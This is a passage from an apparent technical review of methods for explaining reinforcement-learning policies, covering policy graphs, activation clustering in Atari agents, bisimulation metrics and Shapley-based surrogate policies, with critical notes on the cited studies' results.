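- two nodes for totals below 19 against a strong dealer card (7 to 10 or an ace), where it usually stops but sometimes draws
- several nodes with a good hand against a weak dealer card, where it stops, two of them marked critical
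- a final node for the end of the game

A reader can use the graph to summarise the policy as "draw up to 16, then usually stop". Someone who knows blackjack can also see a weakness, because standard strategy is to stop on 13 to 16 when the dealer shows a low card. But the first node merges hands with very different risks. One more card can't take a total of 11 over 21, but it takes a 16 without a usable ace over 21 in 8 cases out of 13. The arrow to the end of the game shows only one probability for all these hands.

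### Three studies of readers

Liu and colleagues tested the mountain car graph against graphs from Topin and Veloso's method and from a 2016 method by Zahavy and colleagues, which shows pictures instead of captions. The participants were 163 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform. Each saw one of three hand-picked frames and had to find the matching node. After learning the right node, they chose the agent's most likely next action.

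| Explanation | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

CAPS was significantly better than each alternative (p ≤ 0.01). The figures in the abstract, 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, cover only the 20 slowest participants in each group.

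People without a graph did far worse than the 33% they would have got by guessing, so the agent's actions in these frames must have been counter-intuitive. CAPS usefully helped people overcome a wrong intuition, but once they knew the node, they only had to read the action off its arrows. The study also doesn't show whether the improvement came from the clusters or the captions, because neither rival graph had captions. Adding captions to the rival graphs would have been a simple way to find out, since CAPS can caption any set of clusters.

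A second study, with students, covered the mountain car and a grid task. Participants used the graph to answer three questions, then explored what-if scenarios in which the agent took a different action in a critical state. They were least accurate on the number of steps the agent would need, which 79.5% got right for the mountain car and 60.8% for the grid. At least 94% correctly gave the chance of failure and the action at a given node. Liu and colleagues suspect that people counted squares on the grid instead of using the graph.

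On the mountain car task, confidence rose for 47.7% of participants and fell for 18.2%. On the grid task, it rose for 29.4% and fell for 19.6%. The abstract's figure of 68.2% matches neither task. People who started with the highest confidence became less confident on average, but they were already at the top of the four-point scale, so their ratings could only stay the same or fall. The study had no group without a graph, so it can't show how much the graph contributed.

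In *xSRL* (2024), Shefin, Le and colleagues, some of whom helped design CAPS, added two numbers to each node, one for expected reward and one for risk. They showed 270 people an agent that steers towards a goal past obstacles while an attacker forces some of its actions, and asked them what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Unprotected agents | Agents with a safety mechanism |
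|---|---|---|
| Numbers for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the combination works best. But each percentage is based on 270 answers, so the combination's 3.7-point lead over the plain graph is only ten answers, about one standard error. The graph's 12-point lead over the numbers for unprotected agents is more convincing. All participants had watched videos of the agent succeeding and failing, and may have learned some of the answers from them.

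### Grouping states by what the policy pays attention to

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object that writing predicates becomes laborious on complex tasks. They also object to clustering states by action and value, as CAPS does. Explaining an action by a cluster that depends on that action is circular, and people have no intuitive sense of a state's value. ASAP instead groups states by the features the policy relies on. It works as follows:

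1. A neural network estimates how likely a state is to belong to each cluster.
2. A further layer turns these probabilities into an attention mask, with a number from 0 to 1 for each feature.
3. The mask moves the less important features towards a baseline, the state in which episodes start.
4. The original policy receives both the real and the masked state, and gradient steps adjust the clusters and masks so that its action probabilities stay the same.

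The formula for step 3 is:

masked state = mask × state + (1 − mask) × baseline

For the mountain car, the baseline is x = −0.5 and v = 0. With a mask of 0.1 for position and 1 for velocity, the state (−0.8, −0.04) becomes (−0.53, −0.04).

The training objective adds two penalties to the squared difference in action probabilities. One is the sum of the mask values, which pushes attention to a feature towards zero wherever the policy can do without it. The other pushes each state into a single cluster. It squares the membership probabilities, rescales them, and trains the network towards the resulting sharper values. With equally large clusters, for example, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The rescaling also discourages the network from putting every state in one cluster.

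Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the masks by giving the policy only masked states as input. In a separate test, they replaced the policy with one fixed action per cluster. The last column shows the results of this second test when k-means is used to cluster the states. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and in Flappy Bird it steers a bird between pipes.

| Task | Clusters | Original policy | Masked states | One action per cluster | One action per k-means cluster |
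|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 5 | −114.4 | −113.1 | −133.1 | −200.0 |
| Cart pole | 5 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 43.9 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73.1 | −72.3 | −96.5 | −500.0 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 479.8 | 492.3 | 457.7 | 2.1 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 305.9 | 305.6 | 337.7 | 51.5 |

Masking with ASAP hardly changed the returns. Masks from three standard methods for measuring a feature's influence cut the Flappy Bird return to 13 or less, though only ASAP trains its masks for this test.

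Even so, the test doesn't prove that a masked feature is irrelevant. In the linear mountain car program that Kohler and colleagues printed, the action at v = −0.012 depends on position. The program pushes left if x = −0.5 and right if x = −0.9. Suppose ASAP puts the first state in a cluster whose mask keeps only the velocity. The baseline position is also −0.5, so the masked state is unchanged and the program still pushes left. Suppose the second state is in a cluster whose mask removes both features. The program then receives the baseline (−0.5, 0) and pushes right. Both actions are correct and both masks give position an attention of zero, but position still matters because the clustering network uses it to choose the mask.

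A stricter test would replace the masked feature with values from other states and check whether the original policy changes its action. Readers also need to know that attention is relative to the baseline. For example, one of ASAP's mountain car clusters has zero attention on both features because the policy acts there as it does at the start.

ASAP needs no predicates, but its user has to choose the number of clusters. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose it by inspecting several runs. They designed the method for states with a few readable features, not for images, and left user studies for future work.

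### What a merged node hides

The test with one action per cluster is good evidence that most states in an ASAP node need the same action. The k-means clusters failed this test on every task, which shows that similarity between states is a poor predictor of the right action. Showing a single action per node can still hide exceptions. In Flappy Bird, for example, the node before the first pipe shows the bird doing nothing, although the agent sometimes flaps there to stay off the ground.

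Liu and colleagues measured the fidelity of CAPS over about 2,000 steps. Its fidelity matched or beat that of the two rival graphs on every task except a grid with a cliff, where Topin and Veloso's method could memorise the agent's actions. The tasks were small, and only the mountain car had a continuous state. Shefin and colleagues used a steering task that also has continuous actions, and found a fidelity of 63.4% for the original agent but only 32% to 34% for agents with a safety mechanism. Liu and colleagues had warned that continuous actions are hard to show on the graph's arrows, and that sorting them into ranges can lose a lot of information.

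When a CAPS node shows several actions, the reader can't tell whether the agent acts randomly or the node merges states in which the agent acts differently. At x = −0.5, the linear program pushes left below a velocity of −0.009 and right above it. If a node covered velocities from −0.02 to 0 evenly, the graph would show 55% left and 45% right, although the program never acts randomly. A similar rule may explain the blackjack nodes with mixed actions. With 18 against a dealer's 9 or 10, standard strategy is to draw if the hand has an ace counted as 11 and to stop otherwise.

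One way to find out how much a graph has lost is to let it control the agent. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, did this on cart pole. In their graphs, states that satisfy the same predicates form a node, a design that Saulières also describes in later work. With ten predicates, the pole often fell or the cart left the track. Climent and colleagues suspected that the graph couldn't represent a pole that leans but stays steady, and added two predicates for this case. (As printed, these apply only if the pole's speed is exactly zero, so the working version presumably allowed some tolerance.)

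With 12 predicates, graphs of 105 agents kept the pole up for all 200 steps in 78.2% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the agents. But the graphs did not reproduce the agents' movements closely. In matching runs, the correlation between the cart's movements under the graph and under the agent was only 0.26.

Merging can also make the transition probabilities misleading. Suppose the car passes through a node for "at the bottom, moving right quickly" ten times, five after a long run-up and five after a short one. If every long run-up ends at the flag and every short one fails, the graph shows a 50% chance of success, although the real chance is either 100% or 0%, depending on the run-up.

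The same problem arises with the time spent in a node. In ASAP's Flappy Bird graph, the bird stays in the node before the first pipe with a probability of 0.98 per step. If the graph is read as a Markov chain, the bird's chance of leaving at the next step is the same whether it has been there for one step or fifty. But in the game, the pipe approaches at a constant speed, so the time of departure is fairly predictable.

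Neither paper tests for this. A simple check is to calculate a node's transition probabilities separately for each previous node and compare them. CAPS would need more data for this check, since 500 steps contain only four or five mountain car runs of about 115 steps. If the probabilities differ, the algorithm could split the node, or include the next state and action in the clustering, as Yasui and colleagues did for walking robots.

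### Summaries written by language models

Language models can also describe a policy in words. *From Actions to Words* introduced one such method, SySLLM, in 2025, and Ben-Porat, Amir and their co-authors presented it in 2026. A captioning program turns each observation and action in the recorded runs into text, and a language model summarises the agent's behaviour from that text. The method assumes that a suitable captioning program exists, so someone still has to decide which features to name, as with the predicates in CAPS.

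The summary can describe patterns that nobody thought to write a predicate for. But because it is prose, it has no transition probabilities to compare with the agent's runs, and nobody can run it as a policy, as Climent and colleagues ran their graphs. A language model could instead write captions for the nodes of a graph, and a program could check those captions against the recorded states. For a caption such as "the car is moving left", the program could count how many of the node's states had a negative velocity.

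## Clusters inside agents that see images

CAPS and SySLLM rely on named features of a state, but an agent that plays from the screen receives only pixels, which have no useful names. To group its states, a researcher first has to decide when two images count as similar.

Straight-line distance between pixel values is the obvious measure, but it fails even in simple games. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has to surface for air. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver. Surfacing refills the air if it has; otherwise, the player loses a life.

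Suppose a frame has 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the diver changes 20 of them by 0.8. The distance between the frames with and without the diver is 3.6. Dimming the whole picture by 0.05 has no effect on the game but produces a distance of 4.2. Pixel distance also doesn't measure how far a small object has moved. Once a ball on a plain background no longer overlaps its old position, the distance is the same whether it has moved two centimetres or across the whole screen.

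Researchers therefore compare the network's activations, the numbers that its hidden units output for a frame. Zahavy and colleagues studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the critic's value for each action and take the action with the highest one. The last hidden layer has 512 units, and each action's value is a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant. So two frames with nearly the same activations in this layer must have nearly the same values, however different they look. Frames with similar values can still have different activations, because the differences can cancel out in the sum. Saulières lists only three works, from 2016 and 2019, that visualise this space of activations.

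### A hand-labelled map of Breakout

Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activations for 120,000 game states. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then drew a map with t-SNE. This technique gives every pair of states a neighbour score. For state i, the score of state j is:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / (sum over all other states k of exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²))

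Here d_ij is the distance between the two states' activations, and σ_i sets the width of the neighbourhood. The algorithm computes scores in a similar way from the points' positions on the map, then moves the points to make the two sets of scores match as closely as it can.

The researchers then coloured the map by features they had programmed by hand. For Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, these included the ball's position and direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether a tunnel led through the wall. They labelled nine clusters:

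| Cluster | What its states have in common |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ball is heading for the unfinished tunnel |
| 2 | The ball is on the right side |
| 3 | The ball is bouncing back from the tunnel |
| 4 and 6 | The ball is above the bricks |
| 5 | The ball is below the bricks, with the tunnel finished |
| 7 | The ball has slipped through an unfinished tunnel |
| 8 | The game is ending |
| 9 | The game is starting |

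Once the agent enters clusters 1 to 3, it stays there until it has dug a tunnel on the left. It then moves to clusters 4 to 7, where it tries to keep the ball above the bricks. This is a good strategy because the ball scores points there and can't fall past the paddle. The map also revealed that when only a few bricks remain, the agent gets stuck and keeps returning to the same states, because the ball bounces in a fixed pattern that misses the remaining bricks.

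Cluster 7 exists because of a bug in the game software. The network gives its states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents how the game works and not only what the screen looks like. That argument is reasonable for cluster 7, but appearance and meaning are hard to separate in the other clusters, because a wall with a tunnel also looks different from one without. The researchers had programmed a tunnel feature before they looked at the map, so they were likely to notice a tunnel strategy if there was one.

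### From a map to a graph

In a longer version of *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) largely automated the labelling. Their semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) is a graph whose nodes are clusters of states. Each arrow is a skill, which here means the whole stretch of play between entering one cluster and reaching the next. The algorithm builds the graph as follows:

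1. It describes each state by three numbers, its two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, and scales them to vary equally.
2. It groups the states with a version of k-means that also takes the states just before and after into account.
3. It treats each observed move between two clusters as a skill, and estimates the skill's average length, reward and probability.
4. It removes arrows with a probability below 0.1.
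5. It repeats this for 15 to 25 clusters and several window sizes, and picks a graph that ranks high on four criteria.

The criteria in step 5 favour graphs with accurate values, compact clusters, few moves between clusters and a predictable next cluster.

The change to k-means in step 2 prevents brief jumps between clusters. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 in three consecutive states, and the centres are at 0.1 and 0.8. Ordinary k-means puts the middle state in the second cluster. With a window of one state on each side, the squared distances add up to 0.66 for the first centre and 0.73 for the second, so the middle state stays in the first cluster. This smoothing makes the graph easier to follow, but it can hide a decisive moment that lasts only a frame or two.

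The SAMDP for Breakout recovered most of the strategy that the researchers had found by hand. They also built 10,000 graphs from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen graph on all four criteria. But this is an easy test, because random clusters scatter consecutive states across the graph. Comparing the chosen graph with ones built from raw pixels or from the activations of an untrained network would be a harder test.

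A better test was whether the graph could predict bad games. The researchers took the highest- and lowest-scoring of 100 recorded games and estimated separate transition probabilities for each group. In 60 new games, an "eject button" went off once the agent's moves between clusters looked more like those of the low-scoring group. The games in which it never went off had a higher average score than the full set of 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. So the moves between clusters contain information about how well the agent is playing. Nobody took over from the agent in these games, so the test doesn't show how much a person would gain by doing so.

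### Gaps that exist only on the map

The SAMDP clusters depend on t-SNE, which can misrepresent how distinct groups are. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. This is because the addition multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the neighbour score by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels.

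Suppose the squared distance is 1 between states in the same cluster and 4 between states in different clusters. The silhouette score, which Deproost and colleagues used to choose the number of clusters, is then 0.5. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the distances 10.05 and 10.20, and the score falls to about 0.015. The clusters have almost disappeared from the data, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same map, with the same gaps.

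Bergam and colleagues also prove that tiny changes to the data can produce completely different maps, and show that a single added point can destroy the visible clusters. These are worst cases, and some require data built for the purpose. Earlier theory guarantees that t-SNE will show clusters if they are compact and far enough apart in the data. A gap on a map of activations is therefore a reason to check whether the two groups really differ, by measuring the difference in the original 512 numbers.

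### Clustering while the agent learns

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, build the map and the clusters into the agent itself. They had released a first version in 2024 as *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. By semantic clustering they mean that the network groups frames by what is happening in them. Their agent chooses an action in five steps:

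1. A feature extractor, the part of the network that processes the image, turns the frame into a list of features.
2. A small network maps these features to a point on a flat map.
3. A vector quantiser, which stores a short list of centres called a codebook, finds the centre nearest to that point. This centre is the frame's cluster.
4. The agent combines the cluster's code with the original features.
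5. The last part of the network computes the action probabilities from the combination.

A control factor keeps the clusters' influence small at first, when they are still meaningless, and increases it as training goes on.

The module adds its own losses to the usual reinforcement-learning loss, because gradient steps have to train the map and the codebook along with the policy. The small network in step 2 has much the same job as t-SNE, which is to keep similar frames close together on the map. The difference is that training adjusts the network's weights, while t-SNE moves the points directly. For a vector quantiser, the standard loss for a map point z and its nearest centre e is:

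loss = ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that a gradient step treats the value in brackets as fixed. The first term therefore moves the centre towards the frame's point, much as k-means does. The second moves the point towards the centre, with a strength set by β. Training with this loss pulls the frames into tight groups, so it partly causes any clear gaps on the finished map.

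This design has advantages over clustering afterwards. Once trained, the agent can place any new frame on the map, whereas standard t-SNE only arranges the frames it was given. This makes clusters comparable across episodes, and Zhang and colleagues show the same ones appearing in three episodes of the game Ninja. The module also assigns clusters automatically, though people still have to describe them. The main disadvantage is that it can't explain an existing agent without further training, and the readable clusters belong to a new agent with a different architecture.

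Zhang and colleagues compared their map with t-SNE using half as many frames and different random seeds. The t-SNE maps changed and broke into fragments, while theirs kept well-separated clusters. Part of this advantage is automatic because their map is a fixed function once training ends, so leaving out half the frames can't move the others. A harder test of stability would be to train two agents with different seeds, give them the same frames, and count how often two frames that share a cluster in one agent also share one in the other.

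### Small jumps and a mushroom

The researchers used games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. They criticise earlier work for relying on Atari games with fixed scenes, where frames from the same part of a game look alike anyway. In Procgen, the same behaviour can occur in front of very different scenery, so grouping frames by behaviour is harder.

Agents with the clustering module scored about as well as ordinary agents trained with PPO, and changing the number of clusters did not lower the scores.

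In Ninja, the player jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the end of the level. Zhang and colleagues describe cluster 1 as "making small jumps" and cluster 7 as "touching the mushroom". The first description is of a repeated behaviour, while the second is of an event that ends the level. They illustrate each cluster with sequences of frames and an average image, and an interactive viewer lets a user point at any place on the map to see its frame. The viewer also revealed smaller groups within the clusters, so the codebook's centres are not the only sensible way to divide the agent's behaviour.

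Zhang and colleagues also asked people to use a five-point scale to rate statements that the frames in a cluster show the same skill, that the frames match the written description, and that the clusters help the rater understand the agent's decisions. The average ratings were between about 4.1 and 4.5.

People evidently found the descriptions sensible, but their ratings would be more informative with a baseline. Consecutive frames of a video usually show the same activity, so people might also agree that a random two-second clip shows a single skill. Raters who have just read "making small jumps" will tend to see small jumps. An odd-one-out test would avoid both problems. Participants would see five short clips from different episodes, four from one cluster and one from another, and pick the one that doesn't belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The statement about understanding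 decisions needs a different test, such as asking people to predict what the agent will do next.

### Whether the policy uses the clusters

A cluster that people can name may not affect the agent's actions. The network might represent the difference between two groups of frames without using it to choose an action. To find out, a researcher has to change only the cluster and see whether the action changes.

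Zhang and colleagues' design makes this easy, because the cluster's code is a separate input to the last part of the network. One could keep a frame's features, replace its code with that of another cluster, and measure:

effect of the code = average over frames of KL(π with the frame's own code, π with the other code)

Here π stands for the action probabilities and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Akrour and colleagues used to limit how much their policy changed at each step. If the effect is close to zero, the policy makes little or no use of the code. That could easily happen, because the code is calculated from features the policy also receives, so it adds no information. The unchanged game scores don't show whether the policy uses the code, since an agent that didn't use its clusters would score about as well as an ordinary one.

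For the DQNs that Zahavy and colleagues studied, part of the answer requires only arithmetic, because the values are weighted sums of the activations. If W is the table of weights, and μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of clusters A and B, then moving from A to B changes the action values by:

W(μ_B − μ_A)

If the result is +2 for left, +2 for staying still and +2 for right, the network predicts a higher score in B, but the difference between the clusters doesn't affect which action it rates highest. If the result is +0.5, 0 and −0.5, the difference favours moving left. The first case is a real possibility for SAMDP clusters, since the value estimate is one of the three numbers that define them. The calculation is only a first check, because averages can mask variation within a cluster.

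The number of clusters also affects what an explanation seems to reveal. Zahavy and colleagues labelled nine clusters in Breakout by hand but limited their algorithm to between 15 and 25, because smaller graphs were too simple to analyse and larger ones too cumbersome. Zhang and colleagues' agents score about equally well with different numbers of clusters, so their scores don't help in choosing the number. A distinction deserves more confidence if it appears with different numbers of clusters, as the one between digging the tunnel and using it did in Breakout.

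### Distances based on what happens next

Activations are useful for comparing frames, but nothing guarantees that distances between them reflect what matters in the game. Another approach is to define the right distance first and train a network to reproduce it. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, call their version Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to states that are themselves close. When each state has only one possible successor, the distance is:

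d(s, t) = |reward in s − reward in t| + γ · d(state after s, state after t)

The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later differences less weight. When outcomes are uncertain, DBC replaces the last distance with a distance between probability distributions. DBC trains the network so that the distance between two frames' internal descriptions matches d.

This solves the problem with the diver. Suppose the frames with and without the diver lead to the same rewards for 20 steps, then to rewards that differ once, by 1. With γ = 0.99, their distance is 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. The dimmed frame has a distance of 0 from the original, as long as the agent plays the same way in both. In tests with simulated robots, DBC performed much better than earlier methods when videos played in the background. Methods that train a network to reproduce the image tend to do badly here because, as *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement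 Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) explains, their training does not reward discarding irrelevant details.

Like SSX, however, this distance can group states that need opposite actions. For example, two corners of a room that are equally far from the door have a distance of 0 between them if the rewards on the way are the same. This grouping works for explaining where the agent is heading, but not for explaining its next action. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bases the distance on how similarly the agent behaves, which is better for explaining the next action.

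Such distances are also hard to learn. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found that the distances can become unstable when rewards are rare. If all the rewards in a batch of data are zero, a distance of 0 between every pair of frames fits the formula perfectly, so the network isn't trained to tell them apart.

The largest comparison so far suggests that the benefit is small. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five methods of this kind, including DBC, on 20 tasks with numerical states and 14 with images. They measured how well each network filtered out distractions, and also trained networks in which only the distance loss shaped the internal description. The distance loss added little in that setting. One leading method did well on the numerical tasks largely because it rescaled the features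 and used an additional loss that trains the network to predict its own next internal state. Ordinary agents without a learned distance were also highly competitive.

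## Readable copies of Atari policies built from feature attributions

Clusters of activations show which frames a network treats alike, but they don't give a rule for choosing an action. Three closely related methods try to produce one using feature attribution, which estimates how much each number in the state contributed to the network's decision. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduced the first, SILVER, for tasks with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) extended it to Atari games. *ReShap* later dropped most of SILVER's procedure and fitted readable policies directly to the network's actions.

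### Dividing a decision between two features

All three methods compute Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are the features of a state, and the earnings are the policy's output. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = sum over all sets C of other features of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

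Here v(C) is the policy's average output over the states it visits in which the features in C have their current values. The second bracket is the change in this average when feature i is also fixed at its current value. The first bracket is a weight that makes φ_i the average of this change over every order in which the features could be fixed.

Suppose a mountain car policy has two actions, −1 for left and +1 for right, and pushes left in the current state. Its average action is:

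- 0 if nothing about the state is known
- 0.4 if only the position is known
- −0.8 if only the velocity is known
- −1 if both are known

If the position becomes known first, the average rises by 0.4. If it becomes known second, the average falls from −0.8 to −1. The Shapley value is therefore (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1 for the position and (−0.8 − 1.4) / 2 = −1.1 for the velocity. The car pushes left because of its velocity, and its position counts slightly against that. The two values add up to −1, which is the action minus the average action. Shapley values always add up to this difference, so readers can check published values.

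The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features because each set of features needs its own average over states. Two features form four sets, but 16 form 65,536. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) call this computational demand an obstacle in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* and propose a faster approximation, FastSVERL.

A Shapley value also explains only one state. Li and colleagues argue that even a large collection of such explanations doesn't let people reproduce or predict what the agent does. They therefore use the values to build a policy.

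### One boundary between two actions

SILVER works as follows:

1. The network runs for 100 episodes, and the algorithm computes the Shapley values of every recorded state. Together they form the state's attribution vector, which is (0.1, −1.1) in the example.
2. K-means groups these vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. The algorithm looks for boundary points, which are vectors about equally far from the centres of two clusters.
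4. It looks up the states that these vectors came from.
5. Linear regression fits a straight boundary to those states. The finished policy takes one action on each side of it.

This suits two actions because each state's Shapley values add up to one of two totals. If the average action is 0, the total is −1 wherever the car pushes left and +1 wherever it pushes right. On a plot of position's contribution against velocity's, the states therefore lie on two parallel lines, one per action, with a single gap between them.

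But K-means doesn't always find that gap. Two states in which the car pushes left might have the vectors (0.1, −1.1) and (−1.1, 0.1), which are 1.70 apart. A state in which it pushes right might have the vector (1.1, −0.1), which is only 1.41 from the first of these. K-means could therefore put a "left" state and a "right" state in the same cluster. The clustering also seems unnecessary, because the network's action in every recorded state is already available.

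Li and colleagues tested SILVER on cart pole and on a version of mountain car without the option to coast. They copied networks trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of each state's value. On cart pole, all three copies scored the maximum of 500 in ten test episodes. On mountain car, the copies of the PPO and A2C networks scored higher than the originals, and the copy of the DQN scored slightly lower. The scores of all three copies varied less between episodes than those of the networks.

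The printed mountain car rules don't all fit these results. Rearranged, they are:

- DQN: push left if v < 0.013x + 0.0033
- PPO: push left if v < 0.35x − 0.3
- A2C: push left if v < 0.003x − 0.12

The first rule is sensible. At x = −0.5 it pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than 0.003, and right otherwise. But the PPO and A2C rules push right in every state, because the velocity never goes below −0.07, while the right-hand side is at most −0.09 in the PPO rule and about −0.12 in the A2C rule. A car that only pushes right never reaches the flag, so neither rule could have beaten its teacher. Li and colleagues presumably tested different rules from the ones they printed. The formulas are short enough that a reader can find this mistake with a minute's arithmetic.

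### Why more actions break the method

Each pair of actions needs a boundary, and k actions form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. That is 36 pairs for the nine actions in *MsPacman* and 153 for the 18 in *RoadRunner*. With this many actions, a state's attribution vector may lie close to several clusters, in which case its distances to their centres no longer show which action the network would take.

Qian and colleagues therefore kept the clusters and boundary points but labelled each boundary state with the action the network actually took there. They then fitted readable policies to these labelled states.

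This makes the labels correct, but there are very few of them. A decision tree for *MsPacman* has to learn nine actions from 36 examples, an average of four per action, although the network played 1,000 episodes. The examples are also unusual by design, since the algorithm favors states between clusters over typical ones. Qian and colleagues still report that the tree copied from PPO slightly outperformed the network on *MsPacman*. This is less surprising if the network relied on only a few actions, as the PPO agent recorded for *ReShap* did, than if it used all nine in complicated ways.

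The published attributions are also hard to interpret. In one of the printed boundary points, the 16 values add up to about 642. That total would lie between −1 and 1 if the values explained an action's probability, and it couldn't exceed 17 if they explained the action's number. They must therefore explain some other output, perhaps the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

### Fitting the copy to every recorded state

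*ReShap* has no clusters or boundary points, and its procedure is much simpler:

1. The network plays 1,000 episodes, and the algorithm records the features and the chosen action at every step.
2. The algorithm computes Shapley values for the recorded states.
3. It fits a readable surrogate to all the recorded pairs of features and actions.

The third step doesn't use the Shapley values from the second, so the surrogates would be exactly the same without them. The attributions only annotate the surrogates, which are built by plain behaviour cloning. DAgger would be easy to add.

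*ReShap* also finds that its linear rules for cart pole perform about as well as SILVER's. This is mild evidence that the clusters contributed little even with two actions, although cart pole is too easy to reveal small differences.

*ReShap* fits three kinds of surrogate. The first is an ordinary decision tree. The second, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and takes the action with the highest score, as the linear mountain car program does. The third, linear regression, computes only one weighted sum, which predicts the action's number. A prediction of 6.76, for example, rounds to action 7. (Qian and colleagues rounded down in 2025, which would have made it action 6.)

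Predicting an action's number makes little sense because the numbering is arbitrary. In *LunarLander*, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. Suppose the network fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half. The best prediction for the group is then 2, so the copy fires the main engine, which the network never does in those states. Logistic regression avoids this problem by giving each action its own score.

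### What the copies earn

The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Task | Teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
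| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails completely on two of the three tasks. The trees do very well on the Atari games but worse on the lander, where logistic regression is ahead for two of the three teachers. So neither the trees nor logistic regression is the obvious choice for every task.

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state. The *MsPacman* agent took action 8 in all 173,506 states, and the *RoadRunner* agent took action 4 in all 278,159. A single-leaf tree copies each agent perfectly, and *ReShap* rightly treats these results as uninformative. They also show why a fidelity score needs a baseline. If a network takes one action in 80% of states, a copy that always takes that action has 80% fidelity, so a tree that reaches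 85% is only slightly better.

The PPO agent for *MsPacman* is only somewhat more varied, using four of the nine actions in its recorded games. One leaf of its tree covers 76,141 states, and the agent took action 7 in 99.7% of them. The tree's near-perfect return is a success, but a more versatile agent would probably be harder to copy.

During training, the Atari agents also received only the sign of each reward. Eating a pellet therefore earned the same reward as eating a ghost, although the game awards many more points for the ghost. This gave agents little incentive to learn a strategy for hunting ghosts, so the tree may have less strategy to copy.

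### When the copy that agrees less earns more

On the lander, the tree copied from DQN agrees with its teacher in 78.0% of states and earns 45.6% of the teacher's return. The logistic regression agrees in 73.0% of states but earns 198.4%. Choosing the copy with the higher fidelity would therefore select the tree, which earns less than a quarter of the regression's return.

Part of the explanation is that fidelity counts every disagreement equally, although some mistakes do far more harm than others. VIPER's weights address this problem, and applying them to the lander would be a sensible next experiment.

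That explains how a faithful copy can do badly, but not how a less faithful one can do twice as well as its teacher. A copy that always agreed with its teacher would get exactly 100% of the teacher's return, so the extra return must come from disagreements, which lower fidelity even when they improve the result. Either the logistic regression chose better actions in some states, or its actions led to easier states. *ReShap* describes the DQN lander as one of its weaker agents, so there was room for improvement.

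The percentages also look more dramatic when the teacher is weak. If the DQN lander had a return of 40, for example, the tree would score 18 and the logistic regression 79. The logistic regression would be clearly better, but neither would be a good controller, because a successful landing needs 200 points.

Qian and colleagues had found the same pattern in Atari games in 2025. A logistic regression copied from PPO agreed with the network in 82.9% of *MsPacman* states but played badly, while a tree copied from DQN agreed in only 54.7% of *RoadRunner* states and outscored its teacher. Interchangeable actions may explain part of this. In a state where the fire button has no effect, a copy that chooses "left" when its teacher chooses "left with fire" lowers its fidelity but not its return.

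*ReShap* uses return as its main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That order is right for a surrogate that replaces the network, but fidelity should come first for one that only explains it, because a copy with twice the network's return is evidently following a different policy.

### Sixteen numbers without names

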